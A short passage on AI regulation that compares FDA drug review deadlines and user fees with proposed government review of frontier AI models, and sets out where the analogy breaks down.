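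Deadlines may also have made approved drugs less safe. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. Testers given 30 days to review a frontier model could feel the same pressure. User fees may also lead reviewers to depend on the companies they examine, so Rasser would have Congress fund his proposed agency directly.

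The comparison has limits. A drug stays the same after approval, and companies test it on patients for years beforehand, so reviewers have far better evidence than anyone has about a model finished last month. The FDA also had long delays to cut, while the American AI reviews so far have taken weeks. Most importantly, a bad drug harms the people who take it, and doctors can often notice the pattern and stop prescribing it. But a model can help an attacker harm people who have never used it, perhaps all at once.
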